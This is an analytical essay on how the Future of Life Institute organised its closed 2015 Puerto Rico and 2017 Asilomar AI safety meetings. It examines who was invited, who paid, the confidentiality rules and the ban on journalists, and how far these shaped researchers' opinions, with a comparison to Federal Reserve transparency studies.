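# How the closed 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar AI meetings were designed to change expert opinion

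## The two meetings and what their organisers wanted to change

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American non-profit, held two invitation-only meetings, the first in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and the second in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. It invited leading artificial intelligence researchers to spend a few days with people who believed that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Company heads, economists, lawyers and philosophers also came.

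During those years, AI safety research (technical and policy work meant to keep AI systems doing what people intend) went from a fringe interest to a field that professors and company laboratories pursued openly. FLI's founders believe their meetings helped cause this change. Whether they are right depends on what the meetings changed and in which people.

### Who held the meetings and who paid

Five people founded FLI in the spring of 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark; Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a graduate student at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. Tegmark (2017) recounts in *Life 3.0* that Tallinn agreed, after an hour's conversation, to donate up to $100,000 a year. On 15 March 2014 about thirty students, professors and other thinkers met at the Tegmarks' house to decide what the new organisation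 should do. They thought biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but broadly agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to help make AI safety research mainstream, and the conferences followed from that goal.

The Puerto Rico meeting, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 79 people, including organisers, in the caption to the group photograph in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The Asilomar meeting, "Beneficial AI 2017", ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop on 3–5 January for researchers with FLI grants. The Asilomar meeting was about twice the size of the Puerto Rico one, with some 157 people named in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017).

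Puerto Rico's funders were Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Tallinn was also involved in. Asilomar had five sponsors: Tallinn, Elon Musk, Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project (a Californian charity) and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (an academic research centre). All except the research centre had a record of supporting work on AI risk. The money for both meetings therefore came largely from people who already thought the subject important.

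### What AI researchers thought in 2014

The worry went back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Writers now usually call such a machine a superintelligence. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that people should work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds one. But Bostrom was not an AI researcher, and by Tegmark's account neither were most of the few people who had worked on the problem over the previous decade. Mainstream researchers tended to ignore them, or to see talk of risk as scaremongering by people who wanted to slow the field down.

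Tegmark had tried to reach a wider public that spring. He wrote an op-ed with Stephen Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The New York Times and many other American papers rejected it, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, where it reached the top of the front page and set off months of press coverage. In the British printing, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), the four complained that few people outside a handful of non-profits did serious research on the risks of advanced AI. The non-profits they named included FLI, which was only weeks old, and CSER. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, according to the University of Cambridge (2014). The op-ed is good evidence of what the risk advocates (those who already argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic)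 were thinking, but poor evidence about the AI profession, since Russell was its only member among the four.

AI researchers had looked at the question themselves a few years earlier. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The brief that AAAI published for the panel included concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA.

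Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panellists also supported more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so a researcher could find the catastrophe far-fetched and still support some of the work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the origins of a new and much longer study to the same panel, so mainstream AI researchers had their own long-term project in the year that FLI began.

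Horvitz and Selman both joined the scientific organising committees for Puerto Rico and for Asilomar. In his Puerto Rico talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described how opinion had moved since 2009. He said that the panel had seen no urgent need for action then, and that its members had felt the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. His main explanation was that machines were beginning to see and hear after more than fifty years of attempts, and researchers could now connect that ability to the planning and reasoning methods they already had. He also pointed to the success of neural networks trained with vastly more data and computing power, and to commercial investment on a scale new to the field. He thought researchers still lacked any consensus about what to do.

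Selman gave no figures, so we don't know how large his "good fraction" was. But as an organiser, he had no obvious reason to credit the change to events before his own conference, so his remark is fairly believable. If he was right, some of the shift later attributed to the meetings had happened before the Puerto Rico meeting began.

A survey also suggested that experts took advanced machine intelligence seriously. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would reach a high level of intelligence by around 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years, and gave about a one in three chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

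They may, however, be the answers of people who were willing to fill in the form. The invitation, which Müller and Bostrom reprinted, said that the results would go into Bostrom's book. It also acknowledged that the survey would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied, and it urged even those who found the exercise futile to take part. An expert who considered the topic silly still had less reason to answer than one who worried about it. This is a selection effect, meaning that people take part in a survey or a meeting for reasons connected with what it is meant to measure. The same problem applies to both of FLI's meetings.

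Tegmark writes that many of the AI researchers he knew who had some concern about risk hesitated to voice it because they feared looking like alarmist technophobes. His acquaintances were probably not typical, and plenty of people had no hidden worry. For example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark later emailed to ask whether he meant 99%, Brooks confirmed that he meant 100%.

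### What the organisers said they wanted

Tegmark says the goal in Puerto Rico was to move the conversation "from worrying to working". He wanted researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects that could start immediately. He also describes the meeting as a chance to clear up misunderstandings and build consensus, and says one of its key goals was to make AI safety research mainstream.

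This was a shrewd aim because people had to concede so little. Tegmark compares it to home insurance, where a modest premium seems worth paying if you think the chance of a fire isn't negligible, even if you don't believe your house will burn down. The sceptics on the AAAI panel had come close to this position in 2009. The plan for Puerto Rico did not require persuading them that an intelligence explosion was likely, which would have been much harder.

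The stated aim of the Asilomar meeting sounds different. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, if there was one. Tegmark also says that he and his colleagues wanted to learn what, if anything, such a varied group agreed on.

These statements allow two readings of FLI's aim. The organisers may have known the conclusion they wanted and designed the meetings to persuade their guests of it. Or they may have wanted to bring together people who rarely met, let them speak candidly, and learn what they thought along with everyone else.

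There is strong evidence that the Puerto Rico meeting was meant to persuade, and most of it comes from Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had decided ten months earlier to make the subject mainstream, and he recalls seeing most of the AI community at the time as a group that he and his worried colleagues "felt we needed to persuade". FLI's stated reason for keeping the press out, "candid and constructive discussions", points instead to an exchange of views. The case for exchange is stronger at Asilomar, since "should it exist" at least allows for the answer no. But one guest, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the meeting looked like an effort to make AI safety a normal thing to talk about, and a wildly successful one.

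The two readings are compatible up to a point. If many researchers already half agreed with the risk advocates but were keeping quiet, then getting them to talk frankly was the best way to persuade the rest. The readings differ on how the organisers would treat a guest who frankly thought the whole subject was a distraction. Organisers who only wanted to hear what people thought would have been as glad to publicise that opinion as its opposite.

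### Three things a meeting can change

A meeting like this can change what a person believes about AI, what they are willing to say in public, and what they think their colleagues believe. Any of these can change without the others, though people tend to treat them all as "changing minds".

Alexander's *Slate Star Codex* post repeats a story from one of the Asilomar talks. A postdoc had been hiding his work on AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was also working on it and hiding it from everyone. The story is third-hand and names no one, and it may have been embellished. Both men already believed the work was worth doing, so arguments about AI would have made little difference to them. But they were wrong about each other, and one honest conversation would have corrected that. They might then both have spoken up in public.

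Public statements can also change when private opinions don't. Someone might sign a document because the other signatories are impressive, or because refusing in a room full of colleagues feels rude. Conversely, a researcher might go home seriously worried for the first time and tell nobody.

Beliefs about colleagues matter most when they become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Applause can create common knowledge because everyone in the hall hears it and knows that the others hear it too, whereas a questionnaire that each guest fills in alone cannot, even if they all give the same answer. Alexander thought Asilomar was very good at creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was joking, but a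 meeting can give researchers new mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think, as well as correct old ones.

Each kind of change needs its own evidence. Measuring whether beliefs changed would require private answers from the same people before and after the meeting, and ideally from similar people who did not attend. Signatures and speeches show what people will say in public. Measuring what researchers think their colleagues believe would require asking them to guess, then comparing the guesses with what the colleagues say.

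### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what is known about the two meetings comes from people who organised them or attended by invitation. The fullest account is Tegmark's book, which he dedicated to the FLI team. He was delighted with Asilomar and was writing the epilogue on the flight home. By then he knew how Puerto Rico had turned out, which may have made his aims for it look tidier than they were. His account is most useful where it includes things an organiser might have preferred to leave out, such as his remark about a group that needed persuading.

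The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) own web pages are reliable for dates, programmes, committees and sponsors. They are less reliable on how the discussions went, because FLI published Asilomar talks only with the speaker's approval and chose which participants to quote. Not everyone it quoted was enthusiastic, though. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman machines were coming soon. He was much more worried about people losing their jobs.

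Alexander had no stake in running the Asilomar meeting and made fun of parts of it. But he was a grateful guest with no background in AI, and the conference's rules kept him from reporting who said what. Two other assessments may have been right, but they came from attendees whose organisations stood to gain. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that Puerto Rico might prove a pivotal moment; he was the executive director of CSER, which had helped to pay for it. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, sent several of its staff and afterwards welcomed the "greater attention and acceptance" that AI researchers were giving its kind of research.

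The recorded talks and slides are better in one respect, because the speakers prepared them before anyone knew how the meetings would go. Selman's slides are the best example. But a talk records only what one person chose to say to that audience, and the conversations over dinner are lost. None of these sources gives the view of anyone who declined an invitation, and their reasons would help show how much of the old reluctance remained.

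## Choosing whom to invite

FLI was a few months old when it began planning the Puerto Rico meeting, and none of its founders was an established AI researcher. It asked busy people to give up a long weekend for a subject that many of them thought silly. Tegmark writes that he and his colleagues expected to have difficulty persuading researchers to come, since they were "outsiders" whom the researchers didn't know.

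To make the trip as attractive as they could, the organizers chose a beach resort in January, kept journalists out and used Tallinn's money to make attendance free. They also picked the least alarming title they could think of. But Tegmark considers Stuart Russell's help more important than all of this. The two first met in a Paris café in June 2014, after they had signed an op-ed together.

### The first acceptances

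Before the meeting, Tegmark called "large numbers of AI researchers" by telephone and Skype. He wanted "a critical mass of participants to attract the other attendees". He doesn't say how many he called, how many refused, or why they refused.

The first acceptances matter most because a prominent researcher deciding whether to attend a strange conference will usually ask who else is going. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser invites sixty researchers. Four will come regardless, sixteen will come once ten people have accepted, another twenty once twenty have, and the last twenty once forty have. If the organiser only sends invitations, four people accept and everyone else waits. If the organiser also calls six of the others and persuades them to accept, the total reaches ten, which is enough to bring in all the rest.

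Suppose the organiser telephones some of the sixteen and persuades six to come anyway. That makes ten acceptances, which is enough for the other ten in that group to accept. The total is then twenty, which is enough for the next twenty people to accept, and once forty have accepted, the rest do too. If the organiser had persuaded only five, the total would have stayed at nine.

Researchers care about who has accepted as well as how many, so one famous guest can be as persuasive as several others. Elon Musk was one of the first famous people to accept. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and he agreed to attend when he and Tegmark spoke by phone a few weeks later. But many AI researchers disliked remarks like that, so promoting the meeting with Musk's name alone would have been risky, and FLI also needed guests whom researchers saw as their own.

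This way of recruiting affects how we should interpret the meeting's results. An open call would have drawn mostly people who already cared about AI risk. Some of the guests in Puerto Rico presumably came because their colleagues were coming, and they may have been quite unworried about the risk. But researchers who thought the subject wasn't worth discussing would have stayed away no matter how many famous people accepted.

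### Peers as hosts

The scientific organising committee for Puerto Rico had eleven members, and nine of them worked in AI. Three of the nine, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014. Peter Norvig was a director of research at Google and had written the standard AI textbook with Russell. Francesca Rossi, of the University of Padova, was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main bodies. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had run the AAAI panel of 2009. The last two of the nine were Russell and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. The committee's other members were Tegmark and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT.

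The committee included people who had written the field's standard textbook and run its conferences, so a researcher could accept its invitation without having to explain to colleagues why they were spending time with alarmists. An invitation from Tegmark alone would have come from a cosmologist promoting a cause. The DeepMind founders were especially useful because nobody could plausibly accuse them of wanting to hold AI back. Tegmark recalls that when Russell mentioned the idea that only Luddites worried about AI, the Puerto Rico audience laughed loudly.

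Tegmark credits Russell with making it possible to assemble this group. It is much less clear how far the committee chose the guests. Horvitz and Norvig don't appear in the group photograph or in the Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), so their names may have helped attract people to a meeting they didn't attend. FLI's own people did the local organising, and Tegmark was the only one of them who was also on the committee. He or people close to him probably had the final say over invitations, but neither he nor FLI has described how they settled the guest list.

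For Asilomar the committee shrank to seven, all of whom had served in 2015. The three DeepMind founders and Shanahan had left, although the founders still attended and spoke. FLI gave no reason for the change, but it may have needed their names less by then, since it could point to the first meeting and to a research programme that Musk had paid for.

### Who came

FLI says the Puerto Rico meeting brought together "the world's leading AI builders" and experts in economics, law and ethics. Readers can roughly check that description against the published biographies.

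The counts below put each person in one group. The risk-organisation group contains anyone, whatever else they did, who had founded, worked for or helped to organise one of four organisations concerned with catastrophic risk: FLI, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studied how to make very advanced AI safe. The counts group everyone else by the main post in their biography, or by their affiliation in the conference programme if the biography is vague or out of date.

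The 2015 count covers all 79 people named in the Future of Life Institute's photograph caption. The 2017 count covers the 80 people listed from Aguirre to MacAskill in the institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), about half of those present. Surnames have little to do with profession, so this sample should reflect the whole meeting to within a few people in each group.

| Group | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 (Aguirre to MacAskill) |
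|---|---|---|
| Risk organisations | 20 (25%) | 14 (18%) |
| AI researchers at universities and non-profit institutes | 18 (23%) | 16 (20%) |
| Technology company staff | 16 (20%) | 24 (30%) |
| Economists and lawyers | 7 (9%) | 4 (5%) |
| Funders and investors | 3 (4%) | 2 (3%) |
| Others, mostly philosophers, psychologists and policy people | 10 (13%) | 20 (25%) |
| No biography | 5 (6%) | none |

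Several people could be placed in a different category. Tallinn paid for much of the first meeting, but he counts under risk organisations because he had founded two of them. Musk counts as company staff, as does Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer. Robin Hanson was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, but his main job was teaching economics. For the 2017 meeting, Yann LeCun counts under Facebook, though he also held a post at New York University. Oren Etzioni counts as a researcher because the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he ran, was a non-profit. Daniel Dewey had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to the Open Philanthropy Project, but under the rule he still counts with the risk organisations.

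The rule also classifies people by employer, not opinion. Russell and Musk had both warned publicly about advanced AI before the Puerto Rico meeting, and Howie Lempel was helping the Open Philanthropy Project investigate catastrophic risks. Adding those three would raise the 2015 count of risk advocates from 20 to 23, or 29% of the people in the photograph.

Even on the narrower count, people from risk organisations slightly outnumbered university AI researchers in Puerto Rico. FLI's description is fairer if it includes researchers at companies, since at least seven of the company staff did AI research. Still, about a quarter of the people in the photograph had already worked for the cause, which matters for any claim about how much the guests agreed.

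The industry participants were also a narrow group. Ten of the sixteen worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, as did four of the eleven committee members. None of the 2015 biographies describes anyone then working at Facebook, Microsoft, IBM or Baidu, so any effect the meeting had within industry was mostly at Google.

Asilomar's guest list was broader. Google and DeepMind again supplied ten people in the half of the alphabet counted here, but that was ten out of 24, alongside staff from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Apple and Amazon. Four came from OpenAI, which did not exist at the time of the first meeting. The share from risk organisations fell, but their number probably rose, since the 14 in the half counted suggest a total of about 28. Risk organisations were also prominent on stage. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*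 (2017) reports that all three of the centre's founders gave talks or sat on panels.

### Newcomers and absentees

Conn's caption names 156 guests at Asilomar. It omits Hassabis and Rao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI, who both spoke, so at least 158 people attended. Of the 79 people in the Puerto Rico photograph, 47 came back. Roughly seven in ten of the named Asilomar guests were not in the earlier photograph, so any difference in mood between the two meetings could as easily be due to the new guests as to people changing their minds.

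Some of the newcomers were among the best-known people in the field. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), spoke on the first morning. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, gave a talk the next day and then joined a panel with Bengio and Etzioni. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, sat on a panel about automation and work.

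Ng's attendance was a success for FLI, because he had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark's book uses him as one of two examples of what it calls techno-scepticism, the view that superhuman AI is too distant to be worth worrying about. The other is Brooks, the roboticist who said he was 100% sure it would not arrive in his lifetime. Tegmark says he brought almost everyone mentioned in the book to Asilomar, but Brooks is not on the list of participants for either meeting.

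Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto researcher who did as much as anyone to establish deep learning, is also absent. His name appears in the 2015 biographies only because he supervised the doctorate of Ilya Sutskever, a guest from Google. FLI has not published a list of the people it invited, so it is impossible to tell whether Hinton and Brooks declined, had other plans or were never invited. If Brooks refused because he thought the subject was a waste of time, his absence would be useful evidence about the limits of FLI's approach.

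FLI also invited people from well outside AI in 2017. Scott Alexander recounts on Slate Star Codex that when he protested that he was unqualified, the organisers told him they wanted people from diverse fields to discuss everything from unemployment to drones to superintelligence. He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. The guests also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

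### For and against a hand-picked mixture

The best argument for putting risk advocates and sceptics in one room is that they knew each other mainly through the press. Tegmark points out that newspapers print people's most provocative remarks, so two people who have only read about each other will think they disagree more than they do. A sceptic who had read about Bill Gates in a tabloid might suppose Gates expected superintelligence any day. Ng's joke about Mars, if it was all someone worried about AI knew of him, might suggest that he cared nothing for safety. Tegmark says Ng does care, but expects advanced AI to take longer, so he prioritizes nearer problems.

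This argument is only partly right. According to Tegmark's own book, Ng also told him that worrying about AI risk was a potentially harmful distraction that could slow the field down. That is a real disagreement about what researchers should spend their time on, not a misunderstanding that friendly conversation could clear up.

The sceptics also differed among themselves. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well), used the Puerto Rico meeting to defend what Tegmark calls digital utopianism, the view that superhuman machines are a natural and welcome next step. Ng was also unworried, but for nearly the opposite reason. People can discover such differences at a mixed meeting, but would not have done so at a workshop of risk advocates.

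Inviting guests creates a selection effect, because the opinions expressed at a meeting can reflect whom the hosts chose. By 2017 some guests also had funding from the hosts. Conn's programme for the workshop before the Asilomar meeting lists 25 people who presented work under FLI grants, including five of the sixteen researchers from universities and non-profit institutes in the 2017 count. A grant doesn't make anyone insincere, and most of these people probably applied because the subject already interested them, but they were unlikely to tell the meeting that research on it was a waste of money.

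An invitation also put determined critics in an awkward position. If they stayed away, they left the argument to everyone else. But any well-known guest helped the organisers by adding to the prestige that attracted others, even one who spent the whole weekend objecting.

The organisers also had no easy way to reach Chinese and Russian researchers. Alexander noted that the Asilomar guests were mostly American and European. Some had good connections in their own governments, but they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. He thought such contacts might help to defuse an arms race before it started, and he asked his blog's readers for introductions. Ng attended, but inviting one executive of a Chinese company was not the same as having a working relationship with Chinese laboratories. None of the biographies from the Puerto Rico meeting describes anyone then based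 at a Chinese or Russian institution either.

### The critics and the reply

Reviewing Tegmark's book for New Left Review in 2018, Impett complained more broadly about the people behind AI safety. He wrote that science popularisers are nearly always physicists, and that the AI safety milieu largely fitted the pattern, "with an admixture of wealthy industrialists". He accepted that AI researchers were involved, but did not think the movement had grown up among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. He also complained that Tegmark wrote little about the role of machine-learning systems in global capitalism.

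Impett was right about the movement's origins, and Tegmark more or less agrees with him. Tegmark and Russell recruited their committee because FLI was not established in the field. But Impett's remark would be unfair as a description of the guests. Only a handful of the people in Puerto Rico were physicists, and AI researchers from universities and companies together outnumbered the staff of the risk organisations.

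His point about capitalism suggests a more serious objection, that people who study the harm AI does today had too little say. Several such people did come to Asilomar. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who worked on discrimination and due process in automated decisions, sat on the panel on AI and law. Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the industry, is in the photograph. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union joined a policy panel with Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch. Goose had helped to win the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and his organisation co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

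This is good evidence that FLI did not shut such critics out in 2017, but it is weaker evidence for 2015. The Puerto Rico guests included David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons. But none of the biographies describes anyone then working for a civil-liberties group, a human-rights organisation or a trade union, even though three hours of the programme were about AI's effect on the economy and jobs.

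These critics attended Asilomar but had no evident say over who else came. The 2017 committee was made up of five AI researchers, an economist and a physicist, who had all helped host the 2015 meeting.

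## Keeping the discussion private

FLI wanted sceptics and risk advocates to speak more freely than they had to the newspapers, so it limited what guests could report afterwards. It also kept the 2015 meeting quiet until it was over, so nobody had to explain in public beforehand why they were going.

### What the rules allowed

FLI let no journalists into the Puerto Rico meeting and held it under the Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927 and is named after a London think tank on international affairs. The Rule lets participants use what they learn at a meeting, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else who took part. *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to events at the American research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), summarizes this as keeping the people confidential but not what they say. Under the official wording, a guest could have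 published an argument heard at the meeting without revealing who made it or who else was there.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained the Rule differently, saying it meant that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". This is stricter than the official Rule about content, because a guest would need the speaker's permission to repeat a remark even without naming them. But it is looser about identity, because speakers could agree to be named and FLI's wording did not cover attendance. FLI later published the guests' names and biographies and a group photograph, which the official Rule, taken literally, forbids.

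Tegmark gives a third version in his book, in which the Rule only stops participants from revealing who said what.

| Version of the Rule | Repeating a remark anonymously | Naming the speaker | Naming other guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Future of Life Institute | Needs permission | Needs permission | No restriction |
| Tegmark | No restriction | Forbidden | No restriction |

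It isn't clear which version the guests had in mind when they spoke. Tegmark stretched the Rule further when he invoked it to keep Musk's donation secret for several days, even though the official wording would have let guests report that somebody had promised money.

For Asilomar, FLI had what it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Conn explains that FLI honoured it by posting videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, and expected to post almost everything. The name suggests a promise between friends rather than a contract anyone would enforce in court.

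Much of both meetings did become public. Most of the Puerto Rico speakers posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), and the full programme links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks. The exceptions are Musk, Hassabis and two lawyers, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck, who may not have used slides. Conn's programme for Asilomar links to videos of all eight panels and of 12 of the 14 main-conference talks it lists by speaker. It has neither video nor slides for the other two, by Shane Legg of DeepMind and Heather Roff, and FLI gives no reason for this.

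The rest of the discussion stayed private. The slides from Puerto Rico don't include the panel discussions or the audience's questions. At both meetings, guests also spent hours in small breakout groups and at meals, which have no published record. Conn doesn't link to any recordings of the panels at the workshop before Asilomar, including a "red-team" panel on what could go wrong with very advanced AI.

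### Why FLI kept journalists out

Tegmark traces the ban on journalists to one event. In October 2014 Musk spoke about space exploration for an hour to more than a thousand students at a space symposium at MIT, and Tegmark thought it would have made great television. At the end a student asked an unrelated question about AI, and Musk's answer included the phrase "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". Most of the media reported only that phrase, generally out of context.

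FLI wanted to build consensus in Puerto Rico by drawing attention to common ground. Tegmark concluded that many journalists were inadvertently doing the opposite. News organisations had an incentive to highlight divisions, because controversy brought larger audiences and more advertising revenue. He thought the resulting coverage made people with different opinions angrier with each other. He gives this as the reason for both the ban and the Chatham House Rule.

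There is some truth in this, but Musk did say it. He had compared AI unfavourably with nuclear weapons only two months earlier, and a reporter could reasonably think that one of the world's best-known technology executives talking about demons was news. FLI was also open to publicity when it could choose what became public, and when. Tegmark had been pleased when his op-ed with Hawking set off months of coverage, and within days of the Puerto Rico meeting Musk was promoting its open letter to his millions of Twitter followers.

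Tegmark says the most alarmist word in that letter was "pitfalls". But according to one headline, Musk and Hawking had signed it "in Hopes of Preventing Robot Uprising", and articles came with pictures of murderous Terminators. He writes that such coverage made him grateful that FLI had barred journalists, though he also found many sober articles among the hundreds he and his colleagues spotted.

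Tegmark was right that a mild document could produce sensational headlines, and the ban couldn't prevent them. But it did stop reporters from collecting quotations from the guests and setting them against each other, which would probably have damaged relations between the guests more than the headlines did. Tegmark has since concluded that news outlets are biased away from the centre on all issues, even nonpolitical ones, but a few weeks of bad AI coverage are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

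### How privacy could help to change minds

A professor who has told an interviewer that worrying about AI risk is silly might hear an argument at the meeting that she can't answer. If a journalist is listening, admitting this could lead to a story about a prominent sceptic changing sides, so she has a good reason to defend her old position or say nothing. In a private meeting, where nobody can quote her, she can concede the point and think about it. A colleague who has worried about AI risk for years can also say so without being named in an article illustrated with a picture of a Terminator.

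The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes James Madison using this argument to defend the secrecy of the 1787 convention that wrote the American constitution. He thought that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stay consistent. In secret, each could drop an opinion when he stopped believing it, and was "open to the force of argument". The Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes a modern version in which secrecy makes compromise easier because outsiders learn only the result and can't tell which politicians changed their views.

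Alexander writes on Slate Star Codex that Asilomar had a similar policy, which discouraged blow-by-blow accounts of who said what so that people wouldn't worry about how others would report their words. He mostly followed it, giving general impressions and attributing remarks to unnamed people such as "one reinforcement learning expert".

His post also shows how easily this kind of anonymity can fail. Alexander praised a Harvard professor who had moderated the discussion at his table, but didn't name him. Commenters immediately started guessing who he was, and one used the published biographies to settle on a likely candidate. Nobody was harmed, but a critical remark would have been just as easy to trace. The official Chatham House Rule avoids this problem by also keeping the guest list confidential.

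Confidentiality also did not protect guests from each other's judgment. A young researcher who thought the subject was nonsense would have had to say so in front of possible employers, senior professors and, in Puerto Rico, a billionaire who had come to support the cause. Their opinions could matter much more to that researcher than those of newspaper readers.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve lost its privacy

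No one has compared open and closed versions of FLI's meetings, but researchers can make a similar comparison for a very different group, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Staff recorded the committee's meetings to write minutes, and members thought the staff then destroyed the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay. It also released the old ones, so researchers can compare what officials said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

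Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these transcripts to find out whether publicity discouraged disagreement. They covered the 72 meetings held from 1989 to 1997. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, would propose an interest rate, and the other officials would respond in turn before the vote. There were 19 officials in all, 12 of whom could vote at any given meeting. Meade and Stasavage coded whether each official agreed with Greenspan in the discussion and, for those with a vote, whether the vote matched what they had said.

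After 1993, officials were less likely to voice disagreement with the Fed chairman. Meade and Stasavage still found this effect after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. How officials voted, which the Fed had published throughout, did not change. Officials also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Discussions became more formal, with more prepared statements and fewer interruptions.

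This is good evidence that people speak more freely when they expect privacy. The officials before 1993 didn't know anyone would ever study their words, so they had no reason to perform for researchers. But the study compares one committee before and after one change, and something else, such as Greenspan's growing reputation, could also have made his colleagues more reluctant to contradict him.

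Publicity also seems to have had a benefit, since people who expect an audience have a reason to prepare. In *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile, internal debate*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat used computer analysis of the language in the Fed's debates and found that publicity made the discussion both better informed and more sterile.

In FLI's case, the Fed research supports only part of the argument. It shows that privacy can make people more candid, but doesn't measure whether candid discussion changes anyone's mind. The candour that Meade and Stasavage found was people contradicting the most powerful person in the room. If the same thing happened in Puerto Rico, the Rule would have made it easier to tell Russell or Musk that he was wrong, as well as to admit that he had a point. That is useful for organisers who want to learn what their guests think,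 but risky for those who mainly want to persuade them.

The comparison is less direct for Asilomar, where cameras recorded the panels. The speakers had more control than Fed officials did after 1993, because FLI asked for their approval before posting anything. But they knew they were being recorded, and some presumably chose their words with that in mind.

Fully open meetings might not have made the frank discussions public. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) argue that committees respond to publicity by holding the real debate beforehand, over lunch or in a colleague's office, and then presenting a united front at the official meeting. They found the Fed's records broadly consistent with this. If FLI had let reporters into the Puerto Rico sessions, the guests could easily have discussed their doubts privately on the beach instead.

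### Whether closed doors improve the arguments

Being candid doesn't make people's reasons better. The political theorist Jon Elster argues that an audience improves debate by making it embarrassing to appeal to self-interest. Speakers have to offer impartial reasons, even if hypocritically, and because they then have to stay consistent, they may eventually come to believe them. On this view, publicity can also change minds, through the same pressure for consistency that worried Madison.

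The evidence for Elster's theory is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Naurin's research on industry lobbyists in the European Union, who already appealed to the common good in private. Making their discussions public risked increasing references to self-interest. Nina Eliasoph found something similar among activists, who talked more about justice in private than in front of an audience.

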